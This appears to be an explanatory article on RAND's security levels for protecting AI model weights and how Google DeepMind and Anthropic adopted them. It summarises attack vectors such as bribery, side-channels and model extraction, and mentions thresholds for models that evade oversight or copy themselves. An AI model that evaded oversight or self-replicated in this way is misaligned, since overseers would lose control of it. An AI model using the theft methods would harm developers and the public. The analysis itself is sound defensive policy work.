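# How RAND's Security Levels Spread into Frontier AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

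## Model weights, safety frameworks and a short chronology

RAND's security levels are a five-step scale for how well an AI company protects the weights of its models, the files that hold what a model has learned, against theft. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in Santa Monica, California, set out the scale in an interim report in 2023 and a final one in May 2024. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that the company should be able to keep out. Irregular, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes a range that runs from opportunistic criminals after money to state operations with very large resources. (Irregular is a security company, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.)

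RAND wrote for AI companies' security teams and the policymakers who deal with them, but use of its scale soon spread beyond this audience. Two leading developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, refer to it in the policies that govern their most capable models. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also draws on it. Some of these documents name RAND's levels outright, while others rework them.

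### Model weights

A language model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture is the layout of the calculation, including how many layers it has and how they connect. The weights are the numbers used in the calculation, and a large model has many billions of them. They start out close to random. In each round of training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training process shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough rounds, the model can write code or discuss chemistry, and that ability is stored in the weights. Any sufficiently powerful computer that holds both the weights and the architecture can run the model.

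The weights are an ordinary but very large computer file. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that Claude's file was about a terabyte when Anthropic had roughly 300 employees, and that Jason Clinton, the company's security chief, spent more time on preventing unauthorized access to it than on anything else.

RAND (2024) singled out the weights because they are the product of all the earlier spending on data, research and, above all, computing power. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a text of some 750,000 words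 would cost less than five dollars. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the stolen file.

Most of the safeguards around a commercial model are separate from it and run on the developer's own servers. Anthropic (2026), in plans first posted in October 2024, listed four layers of them: access checks, classifiers that screen requests and answers as they pass, a slower review of the traffic afterwards, and a procedure for finding and patching new ways around the other three. A thief who runs a stolen copy of the model on other machines bypasses all four. The developer cannot see the thief's requests, close the account or correct the copy.

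Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. A copy of the weights keeps these safeguards, but whoever holds it can train the model further, which can weaken or remove the refusals. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) gives this as the reason for guarding weights against theft, stating that their release may allow the removal of "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

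Once weights have leaked, no one can recall the copies. By 2024, RAND could point to at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and they too lose control of them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. RAND excludes openly published models because there is no point in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download.

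RAND treats model weights as difficult to secure but easier to protect than alternatives such as the architecture or training data, which seems a fair assessment. Many employees need to know the outline of an architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. Training data often come from public websites. Weights are stored in a file measured in terabytes, which is harder to smuggle out unnoticed. Most employees who work with a model never need to read the whole file, so a company can give them tools that use the weights without letting anyone copy them. However, customers expect the model to answer at any hour over the internet, which limits how far a company can isolate the machines that hold the weights.

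A company that loses its weights loses an investment and perhaps its lead over competitors, so it has good reason to protect them. But if the model can help someone build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers, much of the damage falls on people who never dealt with the company. A firm that counts only its own losses will tend to spend less on security than the public would want. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) concludes that Washington must treat the security of leading American AI companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to business judgment. RAND took a milder position in 2024, holding that outsiders have a legitimate interest in how a company manages the risk, whether through regulation or voluntary commitments.

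The public's share of the risk depends on the model. Google DeepMind notes that stronger security brings limited benefit when models of similar ability are already public under weaker protection. The theft of a mediocre chatbot would mostly embarrass its owner. The concern is with models that have particular dangerous abilities, so a developer needs a way to decide in advance which abilities those are and what it will do when a model has them.

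### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states what protections it will apply if its models have certain dangerous capabilities. The level of capability that requires stronger protection is called a capability threshold.

A hypothetical developer writes that a model crosses a threshold when it can coach a person with no laboratory experience through making a known toxin in dangerous amounts. The developer tests each new model during training and again before release, perhaps by having novices attempt parts of the work with and without the model's help. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds filters to the product to catch such requests and secures the weights well enough that an organised criminal group could not copy them. It delays the release until both protections are ready. The filters depend on the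 security because a criminal group with its own copy of the model could run it without them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later.

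By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the policies include measures to secure model weights; the exception is from the South Korean company Naver. Nine use capability thresholds, and eight set conditions under which the developer would halt work on a model. Publication is no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

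### Strong against whom

If the invented framework above had promised "strong security" without mentioning the criminal group, a reader outside the company would have learned almost nothing, because "strong" could describe defences against very different attackers. Password rules and security updates that stop a teenager with downloaded hacking tools may do little against a gang that can pay for custom software. Defences that stop the gang may fail against an intelligence service that can recruit an engineer or tamper with hardware before it arrives.

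A layman cannot tell from a list of security measures, even a long one, which attackers would fail. In October 2024 Anthropic described, in general terms, the controls it planned for its next tier of security. They included approval by more than one person before anyone accesses the weights, fake weights planted as bait for intruders, and sweeps of its offices for listening devices. The list suggests that Anthropic takes theft seriously, but even an expert would want more detail to judge which attackers these controls would stop. No sensible company publishes that detail, because it would help the attackers too.

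RAND argued that AI developers need a common vocabulary for security. Each company assesses threats and designs defences in its own way, and RAND accepted that companies cannot responsibly share all the details. But one security team's idiosyncratic view can harm people outside the company if it is mistaken. RAND gave safety frameworks as an example, citing Anthropic's 2023 policy and one that OpenAI published that December. For such policies to work, it argued, people inside and outside the company need a shared understanding of how much security a set of measures actually provides. A scale based on attackers' capabilities offers that understanding, and lets a company keep its methods private while making a claim that another expert could dispute.

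One such dispute began in December 2026, when the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five levels. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays the report and says the third level is enough to keep out criminal groups without state backing, but not skilled hackers working for a government. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below the third level, a small difference that matters on a five-level scale. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account.

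There is therefore little evidence about the two companies' real defences. Still, everyone involved knew what the claim meant and what sort of evidence would refute it. They could hardly have known this if the newspaper had merely called the companies' security weak. A developer that writes a RAND level into its framework likewise specifies the kind of attacker its defences are meant to stop, but the framework cannot show whether they would.

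### Chronology

The first safety framework is older than RAND's Security Levels, so RAND was writing for a kind of document that already existed. The dates below for the developers' framework versions come from Anthropic's changelog and the list on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page.

- 19 September 2023: Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0, takes effect.
- 2023: RAND publishes its interim report on securing model weights.
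- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework.
- May 2024: RAND publishes its final report, which it announces on 30 May in a newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024).
- 15 October 2024: Anthropic's version 2.0 replaces detailed lists of required safeguards with standards to meet.
- 4 February 2025: Google DeepMind publishes version 2.0.
- July 2025: The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears.
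- 22 September 2025: Google DeepMind publishes version 3.0.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its policy as version 3.0, which names RAND's fourth level, SL4, as the commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted with approval.
- 17 April 2026: Google DeepMind's version 3.1 recommends a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, with RAND's SL2 as its baseline.
- 8 July 2026: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) takes effect, with SL4 among its recommendations for the whole industry; Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December.

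## How RAND derives security levels from attackers

RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes by resources and skill, listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, and estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method. It then defined one security level for each class, with the security goal of keeping that class out. Each level also has benchmark measures, which are protections a company would probably need to reach that goal. RAND offered these measures as guidance for security teams, not as a compliance regime.

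### The interviews

Most of the raw material is expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, although the report's conclusion puts the number at 31:

- 8 senior information security staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 government national security staff who specialise in information security
- 6 prominent experts from the information security industry
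- 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations
- 2 experts on insider threats, meaning people who abuse their access to an organisation

Nearly half of the interviewees worked for the kind of company whose security RAND was studying. The experts RAND thanks by name include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief.

In early, open-ended interviews, RAND asked experts which attacks AI companies overlook, which public cases showed an attack working, and which protections they would most recommend after weighing cost and lost productivity. Later it sent them drafts of the attacker classes and the list of attack vectors, a table of scores to fill in or dispute, and successive versions of the measures for each level. It used written sources, such as academic papers and government documents, mainly to support particular claims and find real cases.

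### Five classes of attacking operation

RAND calls the classes operational capacity categories and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each class covers operations up to roughly the following size.

| Class | RAND's name for it | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
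| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure, but no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has fewer resources but significant access |
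| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the means to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to build |

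The names are only examples, and where a name conflicts with the stated resources, the resources define the class. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it, although real attackers' money, expertise, staff and access do not always rise together. RAND acknowledges that it combines these into a single scale to make rough comparison possible. The budget grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, but only tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4.

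The classes describe operations, so the same group can appear in more than one of them. A skilled criminal gang that sends one malicious email to thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation. If it spends months on a single AI company, that operation is OC3. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states prioritize above all others. The class of attack an AI company faces from a foreign government therefore depends heavily on how high the company ranks among that government's priorities.

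OC3 differs from the other classes because it groups a disgruntled employee with ten professional hackers who have a million dollars. RAND grouped them because robust protection against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. The third security level must therefore hold against a senior member of the company's own research team as well as against criminal groups, the only attackers mentioned in the press reports of December 2026.

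### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND next compiled a list of attack vectors, each a distinct way to access the weights or get closer to accessing them. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had carried out such an attack successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. The list covers only theft, so it leaves out attacks with other aims, such as corrupting a model's training data.

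The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. The table below lists one vector from each category, with RAND's scores for how feasible it is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Category | Vectors | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw that the victim has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
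| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering, such as a fake login page | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the system's code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding an extra, less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Working out the weights from the model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
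| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Walking up to a sensitive machine | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with outside code that the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Many of the real cases RAND cites are mundane. The breach of the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix for the flaw had existed for more than two years. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives a distant attacker control of a computer sells for $180. Other cases involved physical force. In the fourth break-in in two years at a Chicago data centre, robbers incapacitated the guard. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers forced their way into data centres across the country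 and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

Evidence on the AI-specific vectors was much thinner. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its weights. The experts' opinions of this ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. In model distillation, the attacker uses the answers to train a new model that imitates the original. RAND includes distillation because it gives the attacker a rough equivalent of the weights without access to the file.

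Real attacks usually chain several vectors. The thieves who stole customers' financial data from the retailer Target first broke into its heating and air conditioning contractor, then used the contractor's connection to get into Target's network. Strength in one category therefore does not make up for weakness in another. A company may have excellent passwords and well-patched software, but a thief can bypass both if a researcher has left a spare copy of the weights on a forgotten server.

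### What a score measures

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. Each score applies to a single operation against a single target, and RAND defined fairly precisely for the experts what counts.

RAND assumes the victim is a technology company with only average security for the industry, roughly what RAND lists for its first security level. Such a company encrypts its weights, requires a second proof of identity at login for sensitive accounts, normally installs software updates within two weeks and reviews its security once a year. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant chip, RAND assumes the victim also has that defence.

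An attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if more steps are needed. Running malicious code on an office laptop would not count if it brought the attacker no closer to the weights.

The estimate also depends on whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk. For example, RAND thinks a state's armed forces could fairly easily seize a data centre, but military takeover scores only 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5 because few governments would accept the retaliation.

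The table's scores apply to companies with ordinary security. Bribery scores 4 for OC3, meaning a criminal group would succeed 60 to 80 percent of the time against such a company. That score does not apply to a company that has spent two years preparing for bribery. RAND published no second table for better-defended companies, so the claim that a given set of measures lowers the odds enough rests on the experts' judgment alone.

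An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If ten independent operations each had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

RAND based the scores on what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. It did not calculate averages because some experts answered in words or ranges. RAND first asked experts for their own estimates, then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where experts debated the scores. It overruled experts only when the record contradicted them, such as when someone called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out several times. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores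 they thought were wrong. Some scores may therefore reflect the opinions of a few people with strong views more than those of the whole group.

### From scores to levels

RAND's wording of the five security goals follows the attacker classes closely. In each case the subject is a system that holds model weights.

- **SL1** "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1).
- **SL2** "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" (OC2), in which the attackers make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
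- **SL3** "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3).
- **SL4** "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" (OC4).
- **SL5** "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the very best of those institutions (OC5).

A company at SL4 can likely stop most standard state operations, but a leading state can run more than 100 of those a year, so reaching SL4 does not guarantee that the weights are safe from such states. RAND defines SL5 in even weaker terms, and it judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach that level.

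RAND placed each protection against a given attack vector at the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that vector. Under this rule, a company should start defending against an attack once the attackers it worries about have more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding.

Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. An amateur or a lone professional is unlikely to corrupt an employee, so SL1 and SL2 need no special protection against bribery. The score rises at OC3, so protections start at SL3, where the benchmark includes background checks on all employees, repeated screening of those with access to the weights, and a requirement that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. SL2 has none of these, and RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

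When the rule is applied to the whole table, ten vectors are feasible for OC1. Five more become feasible at OC2, fourteen at OC3, eight at OC4 and one at OC5. By this count, the move from SL2 to SL3 adds the most new kinds of attack.

The rule alone cannot explain the SL5 benchmark, which is long and demanding even though military takeover is the only vector that first becomes feasible at OC5. This is partly because many attacks that were already feasible become much more likely to succeed at OC5. The score for getting into a network with no outside connection, for example, rises from 2 to 4. RAND also wanted several layers of defence in case one failed, and it adjusted the lists over repeated rounds with the experts.

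RAND made exceptions in both directions. An amateur who leaves an infected USB stick in a car park has some chance of getting an employee to plug it in (a score of 2 for OC1), but training against this first appears at SL2. Guards at the data centre appear at SL1, even though walking up to a sensitive machine becomes feasible only at OC3. This may be because any standard cloud provider includes guards at no extra charge.

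### What separates SL3 from SL4

A company begins to defend itself against states when it moves from SL3 to SL4. RAND counts eight attack vectors that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and suggests that many companies may not be considering them. Its table contains nine such vectors, however, eight that become feasible at OC4 plus military takeover. The table below matches those eight by subject with measures that RAND introduces at SL4. RAND itself does not assign measures to individual vectors.

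| Vector | OC4 | OC5 | Related measure at SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeating physical access controls, such as digital locks or cameras | 3 | 5 | Guards as well as digital systems on every route to the weights |
| Getting an agent hired | 3 | 5 | A reliability programme like the one for US nuclear weapons personnel |
| Using leverage over the company as an organisation | 3 | 5 | Vetting of investors and others with influence |
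| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 | Stronger guarding than at SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions | 2 | 3 | No untrusted devices in the room, and no view of the machines through a window |
| Breaking into protected hardware, for instance by freezing its memory chips | 2 | 3 | Processors that keep the weights encrypted and resist tampering |
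| Working out the weights from the model's answers | 2 | 3 | Small random changes to the model's output |
| Planting deliberate weaknesses in products that control access | 2 | 2 | Audits of the code in all hardware |

Most of these attacks involve getting a person or a piece of equipment close to the weights, or gaining influence over the people who guard them. Few are hacking in the everyday sense, so a company with an excellent software security team could be at SL3 and still have no defense against half of the list.

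States also use some of the same methods as criminals, but on a larger scale. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Criminals can buy individual zero-days for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, but states have a steady supply. Chinese law, for example, requires researchers to report such flaws to the government before they tell the company. Access to zero-days at scale scores 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4. RAND argues that an attacker with fifty zero-days is a different problem from one with two, because the attacker with fifty can break through one layer of software defence after another, including the monitoring that should raise the alarm.

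The scores behind this step are also among the least certain. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 and about ordinary hacking, but much less about OC4 and OC5, and about break-ins, spies and supply chains. They were especially divided over side-channel attacks and access to zero-days at scale. RAND suspects that its estimates for states are too low, because several national security experts told it that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

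### The benchmark measures

The benchmarks are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has everything on the lists for SL1 to SL3. SL1 consists mostly of protections that come with modern devices and cloud services. The main measures at the higher levels, according to RAND, are these:

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | On servers only, never on laptops | In a few centrally managed places, on machines with no other use | In protected setups, physically separate from the outside world | In a completely isolated network, or in special devices that cannot release them |
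| Who can use them, and how | Relevant staff, with a hardware security key; the system logs every use | Approved staff, through interfaces that make copying hard | As SL3, but every connection passes through simple, specialised hardware | Nobody alone; mostly on site and in person |
| Limits on outgoing data | None | One option: under 1 percent of the weights' size a year | For all connections, for example 5 percent of the weights' size a year, enforced by hardware | 50 GB a month from the isolated network, with several people's approval |
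| Deadline for security updates | 7 days for personal devices, 21 for production systems | 2 and 7 days for critical updates | As SL3 | As SL3 |
| Staff | Regular training and fake phishing emails | Insider threat programme; screening every six months for people with access | Monitoring of some employees; occasional integrity tests | Physical protection for senior officials and people with access |
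| Testing | Review and test attack by an accredited outside firm | Elite outside team with access to the code and employee credentials | Outside team with a record against foreign intelligence services; regular attempts to smuggle weights out | A dedicated team that hunts for new zero-days |
| Security team | Someone qualified always on call | At least 24 people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people or more | As SL4 |
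| Independent security layers | No number given | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A layer counts as independent if it would hold after an attacker had defeated all the others. Testers try each layer separately, and if any one fails, the whole system is counted as failing. RAND requires more layers at higher security levels because it expects stronger attackers to have more zero-days.

SL2 is good ordinary security practice applied everywhere. RAND's main concern at this level is gaps in coverage, even one email account without proper two-factor authentication or one untracked copy of the weights. Hardware security keys matter because the simpler methods common at SL1, such as codes sent by text message, do not stop a moderately skilled phisher.

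SL3 starts from the assumption that the attacker may already be inside. Even authorized staff can no longer read the weights directly, since anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND describes three ways for them to go on working:

- They can use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns text. The check has to be strict. A function that returns one weight at a time looks harmless, but a thief can simply call it again and again until the file is complete.
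- They can run whatever code they like on a server that lets very little data out.
- They can work freely on machines with no outside connection, in a room where nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

For the server with restricted output, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and a cap on the number of accounts, for example 50. One researcher would need more than 80 years to steal a one-terabyte model. But a hacker might control many accounts at once, and with all 50 the theft would take 20 months. A thief may not need the whole file, because a model still works fairly well with its weights stored at lower precision. RAND therefore advises companies to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is, which cuts the time for 50 accounts to two months. The quota works well against a lone insider, but to stop a hacker inside the network, the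 company also needs to notice the unusual traffic.

The SL3 benchmark also allows at most 100 people to run arbitrary code on the restricted server, 50 to use the isolated machines and 20 to copy the weights. The restrictions hinder research. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, so they do not fit any of the three arrangements.

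At SL4, RAND stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the points on which security depends. A program that limits outgoing data may have a flaw, so the limit should be physical, such as a cable that cannot carry more. Another central measure is confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the processor decrypts the weights, runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on the graphics processors that run AI models, and existing versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

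SL4 also changes how the company makes decisions. The security team can veto product and workplace plans, even commercially important ones, and the company accepts slower work to prevent leaks. Employees need an exception to bring phones or other unauthorized devices near the network.

SL5 requires maximum isolation. Armed guards protect the site, and staff regularly inspect the machines for drill holes and swapped cables. Lost keys to the weights cannot be recovered, because a recovery procedure would give attackers another way in. Protection should match what the US government requires for some of its most sensitive secrets. To serve customers from such a setup, a company would need a new kind of device, modelled on the hardware security modules that banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys. The device would hold the weights, answer queries and allow limited further training, but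 have no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

RAND expected companies to raise their security in stages. Its summary lists eight urgent priorities for 2024, most of them from SL3: fewer people with access, interfaces that resist copying, insider threat programmes, several layers of defence and serious outside testing. RAND thought companies could do most of this within about a year, and found that the frontier developers had not yet fully done it. Confidential computing, an SL4 measure, was also on the list.

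### From the interim report to the final one

The 2023 interim report was a working paper on the same subject. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and Jeff Alstott worked on both versions. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, co-authored the interim report, and RAND thanks him in the final report among the people who helped with editing, review and strategy. Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley joined as authors for the final report.

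Some of the evidence in the final report must be new, because it concerns events from 2024. In January, researchers disclosed a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a graphics processor's memory, possibly including model weights. In March, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that they could extract the embedding matrix of several OpenAI models using ordinary customer access. The matrix is only a small part of a model's weights, but the result made model extraction harder to dismiss as purely theoretical. Both cases strengthened the AI-specific category, which had few real examples.

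The final report does not describe how the levels changed after 2023. RAND revised the report once, in June 2024, to add acknowledgments, correct the formatting and extend the appendix on attack vectors, without changing the levels. By then, some future users of the scale had already seen parts of it in draft, because RAND had shared the attacker classes and benchmarks with the experts it interviewed, many of whom worked at frontier AI companies.

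## How Google DeepMind assigns a security level to each capability threshold

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level, based on RAND's scale, for each of its main capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It briefly explains each choice. The current version recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, for models that could help cause severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends SL3 for a model that has greatly sped up AI research and SL4 for one that can fully automate it. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google has left itself several ways to accept less security than they specify.

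### From Google's own tiers to RAND's levels

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had five security tiers of its own. Google matched most of them roughly to levels in RAND's 2023 interim report.

| Google's tier | Main protection | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor authentication | None given |
| 1 | Limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models | 3 |
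| 2 | Outside the core research team, nobody can reach the weights alone without a business need | 3 to 4 |
| 3 | Developers reach the weights only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations | 4 |
| 4 | People generally cannot reach the weights at all; confidential computing protects them | 5 |

Version 1.0 also listed seven CCLs, but Google left matching them to tiers for later versions. A reader could not tell, for example, whether a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon would need tier 1 or tier 4. Google did promise that no model would reach a CCL without "appropriate" security, and that it would pause development if necessary.

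Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) dropped the tiers and used RAND's levels directly. Version 3.0 (September 2025) redefined most of the thresholds. The current version, 3.1 (2026), raised the security level for all three kinds of misuse. In the table below, a dash means that the version had no such CCL.

| What the model can do | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (Feb 2025) | 3.0 (Sept 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
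|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited means make weapons of mass destruction | No level (biological only) | SL2 | SL2 | 2+ |
| Help experts develop new biological threats | No level | – | – | – |
| Automate cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations | No level | SL2 | – | – |
| Give major help with severe cyberattacks | No level | SL2 | SL2 | 2+ |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | – | – | SL2 | 2+ |
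| Greatly accelerate AI research | No level | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Fully automate AI research | No level | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |
| Acquire resources and run copies of itself | No level | – (a footnote calls SL2 adequate) | – | – |
| Evade oversight well enough to undermine human control | – | No level | No level | – (now a tracked level, with no security level) |

The levels have changed only once since February 2025, but the thresholds have changed more. For accelerated AI research, version 1.0 gave a tripling in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 cover only a model that "has been used" in this way, and give no number. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions in version 3.0 to identify the threats that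 warrant the most rigorous governance. Under the new wording, however, a model crosses this threshold only after the acceleration has happened.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. One covers weapons and the other covers a model's ability to evade oversight, and neither has a recommended security level. According to the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this was the only update without a press release. Google DeepMind instead added a passage about the tracked levels to its September announcement.

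### The reasons behind the levels

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, describes the aim of assigning security levels as finding where the strongest protections are needed while preserving access and innovation. Google DeepMind recommended the highest levels for AI research capabilities because their uncontrolled spread could make it much harder for society to manage rapid progress in AI.

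Google justifies the security levels in version 3.1 of its framework with four considerations: who would gain from a stolen copy of the model, whether those people could steal it, how the harm would unfold, and how much the security would slow research. It does not apply all four to every threshold, and it has no formula for weighing them against each other.

| Threshold | Who would gain | Could they steal it? | How harm would unfold | Cost to innovation | Level |
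|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | People with low to medium resources | Unlikely to pose an OC3-level threat | Some weapons are hard to defend against | Not discussed | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Possibly well-resourced states | Not discussed | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit it | Higher levels are probably not worth the cost | 2+ |
| Manipulation | Not discussed | Not discussed | Fairly slowly, and social defences are viable | Counts against costly measures | 2+ |
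| Accelerated AI research | Anyone trying to build more powerful models | Not discussed | Possibly lasting damage to society's ability to govern AI | Counts against the costliest levels | SL3 |
| Automated AI research | Anyone with enough computing power, or AI systems themselves | Not discussed | Quickly, and perhaps with no effective defence | Accepted | SL4 |

Google discusses the thief's abilities only for weapons. This omission matters most for cyberattacks, because Google accepts that states might want a model capable of them but recommends a security level that isn't meant to keep states out. Google must therefore be arguing that the theft would do limited damage. Version 2.0 made this argument more openly, calling the net harm from theft "relatively ambiguous" because cybersecurity might improve along with the models.

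That may be right in the long run, because defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software, and once they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it. But a hospital or water company may take months to install a fix, while a thief can start using a stolen model straight away, without the developer's safeguards. Google's argument depends on how long defenders would need to catch up, but Google does not estimate this.

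Google's reasoning on manipulation is similar but easier to accept. Changing many people's beliefs takes repeated contact with them, which gives journalists, platforms and governments some time to react. Google also calls this threshold exploratory and says its assessment may change substantially.

### The weapons threshold

The weapons CCL covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google's argument for the security level has four steps, the last of which it leaves implicit:

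1. The people most likely to benefit from the model have low to medium resources.
2. Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so the theft or leak of the weights could be highly damaging.
3. People with such resources are unlikely to be able to attempt a theft at the level of OC3, RAND's class for organised criminals and insiders.
4. The weights therefore do not need the full protection of SL3.

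The third step is plausible for a small terrorist cell that tries to steal the weights itself, but someone else could steal them and pass them on. A criminal group with no interest in nerve gas might still steal the weights because they are valuable, then sell copies or publish them if an extortion attempt failed. Google mentions leaks as well as theft in its second step, and leaked weights are available to people who could never have stolen them.

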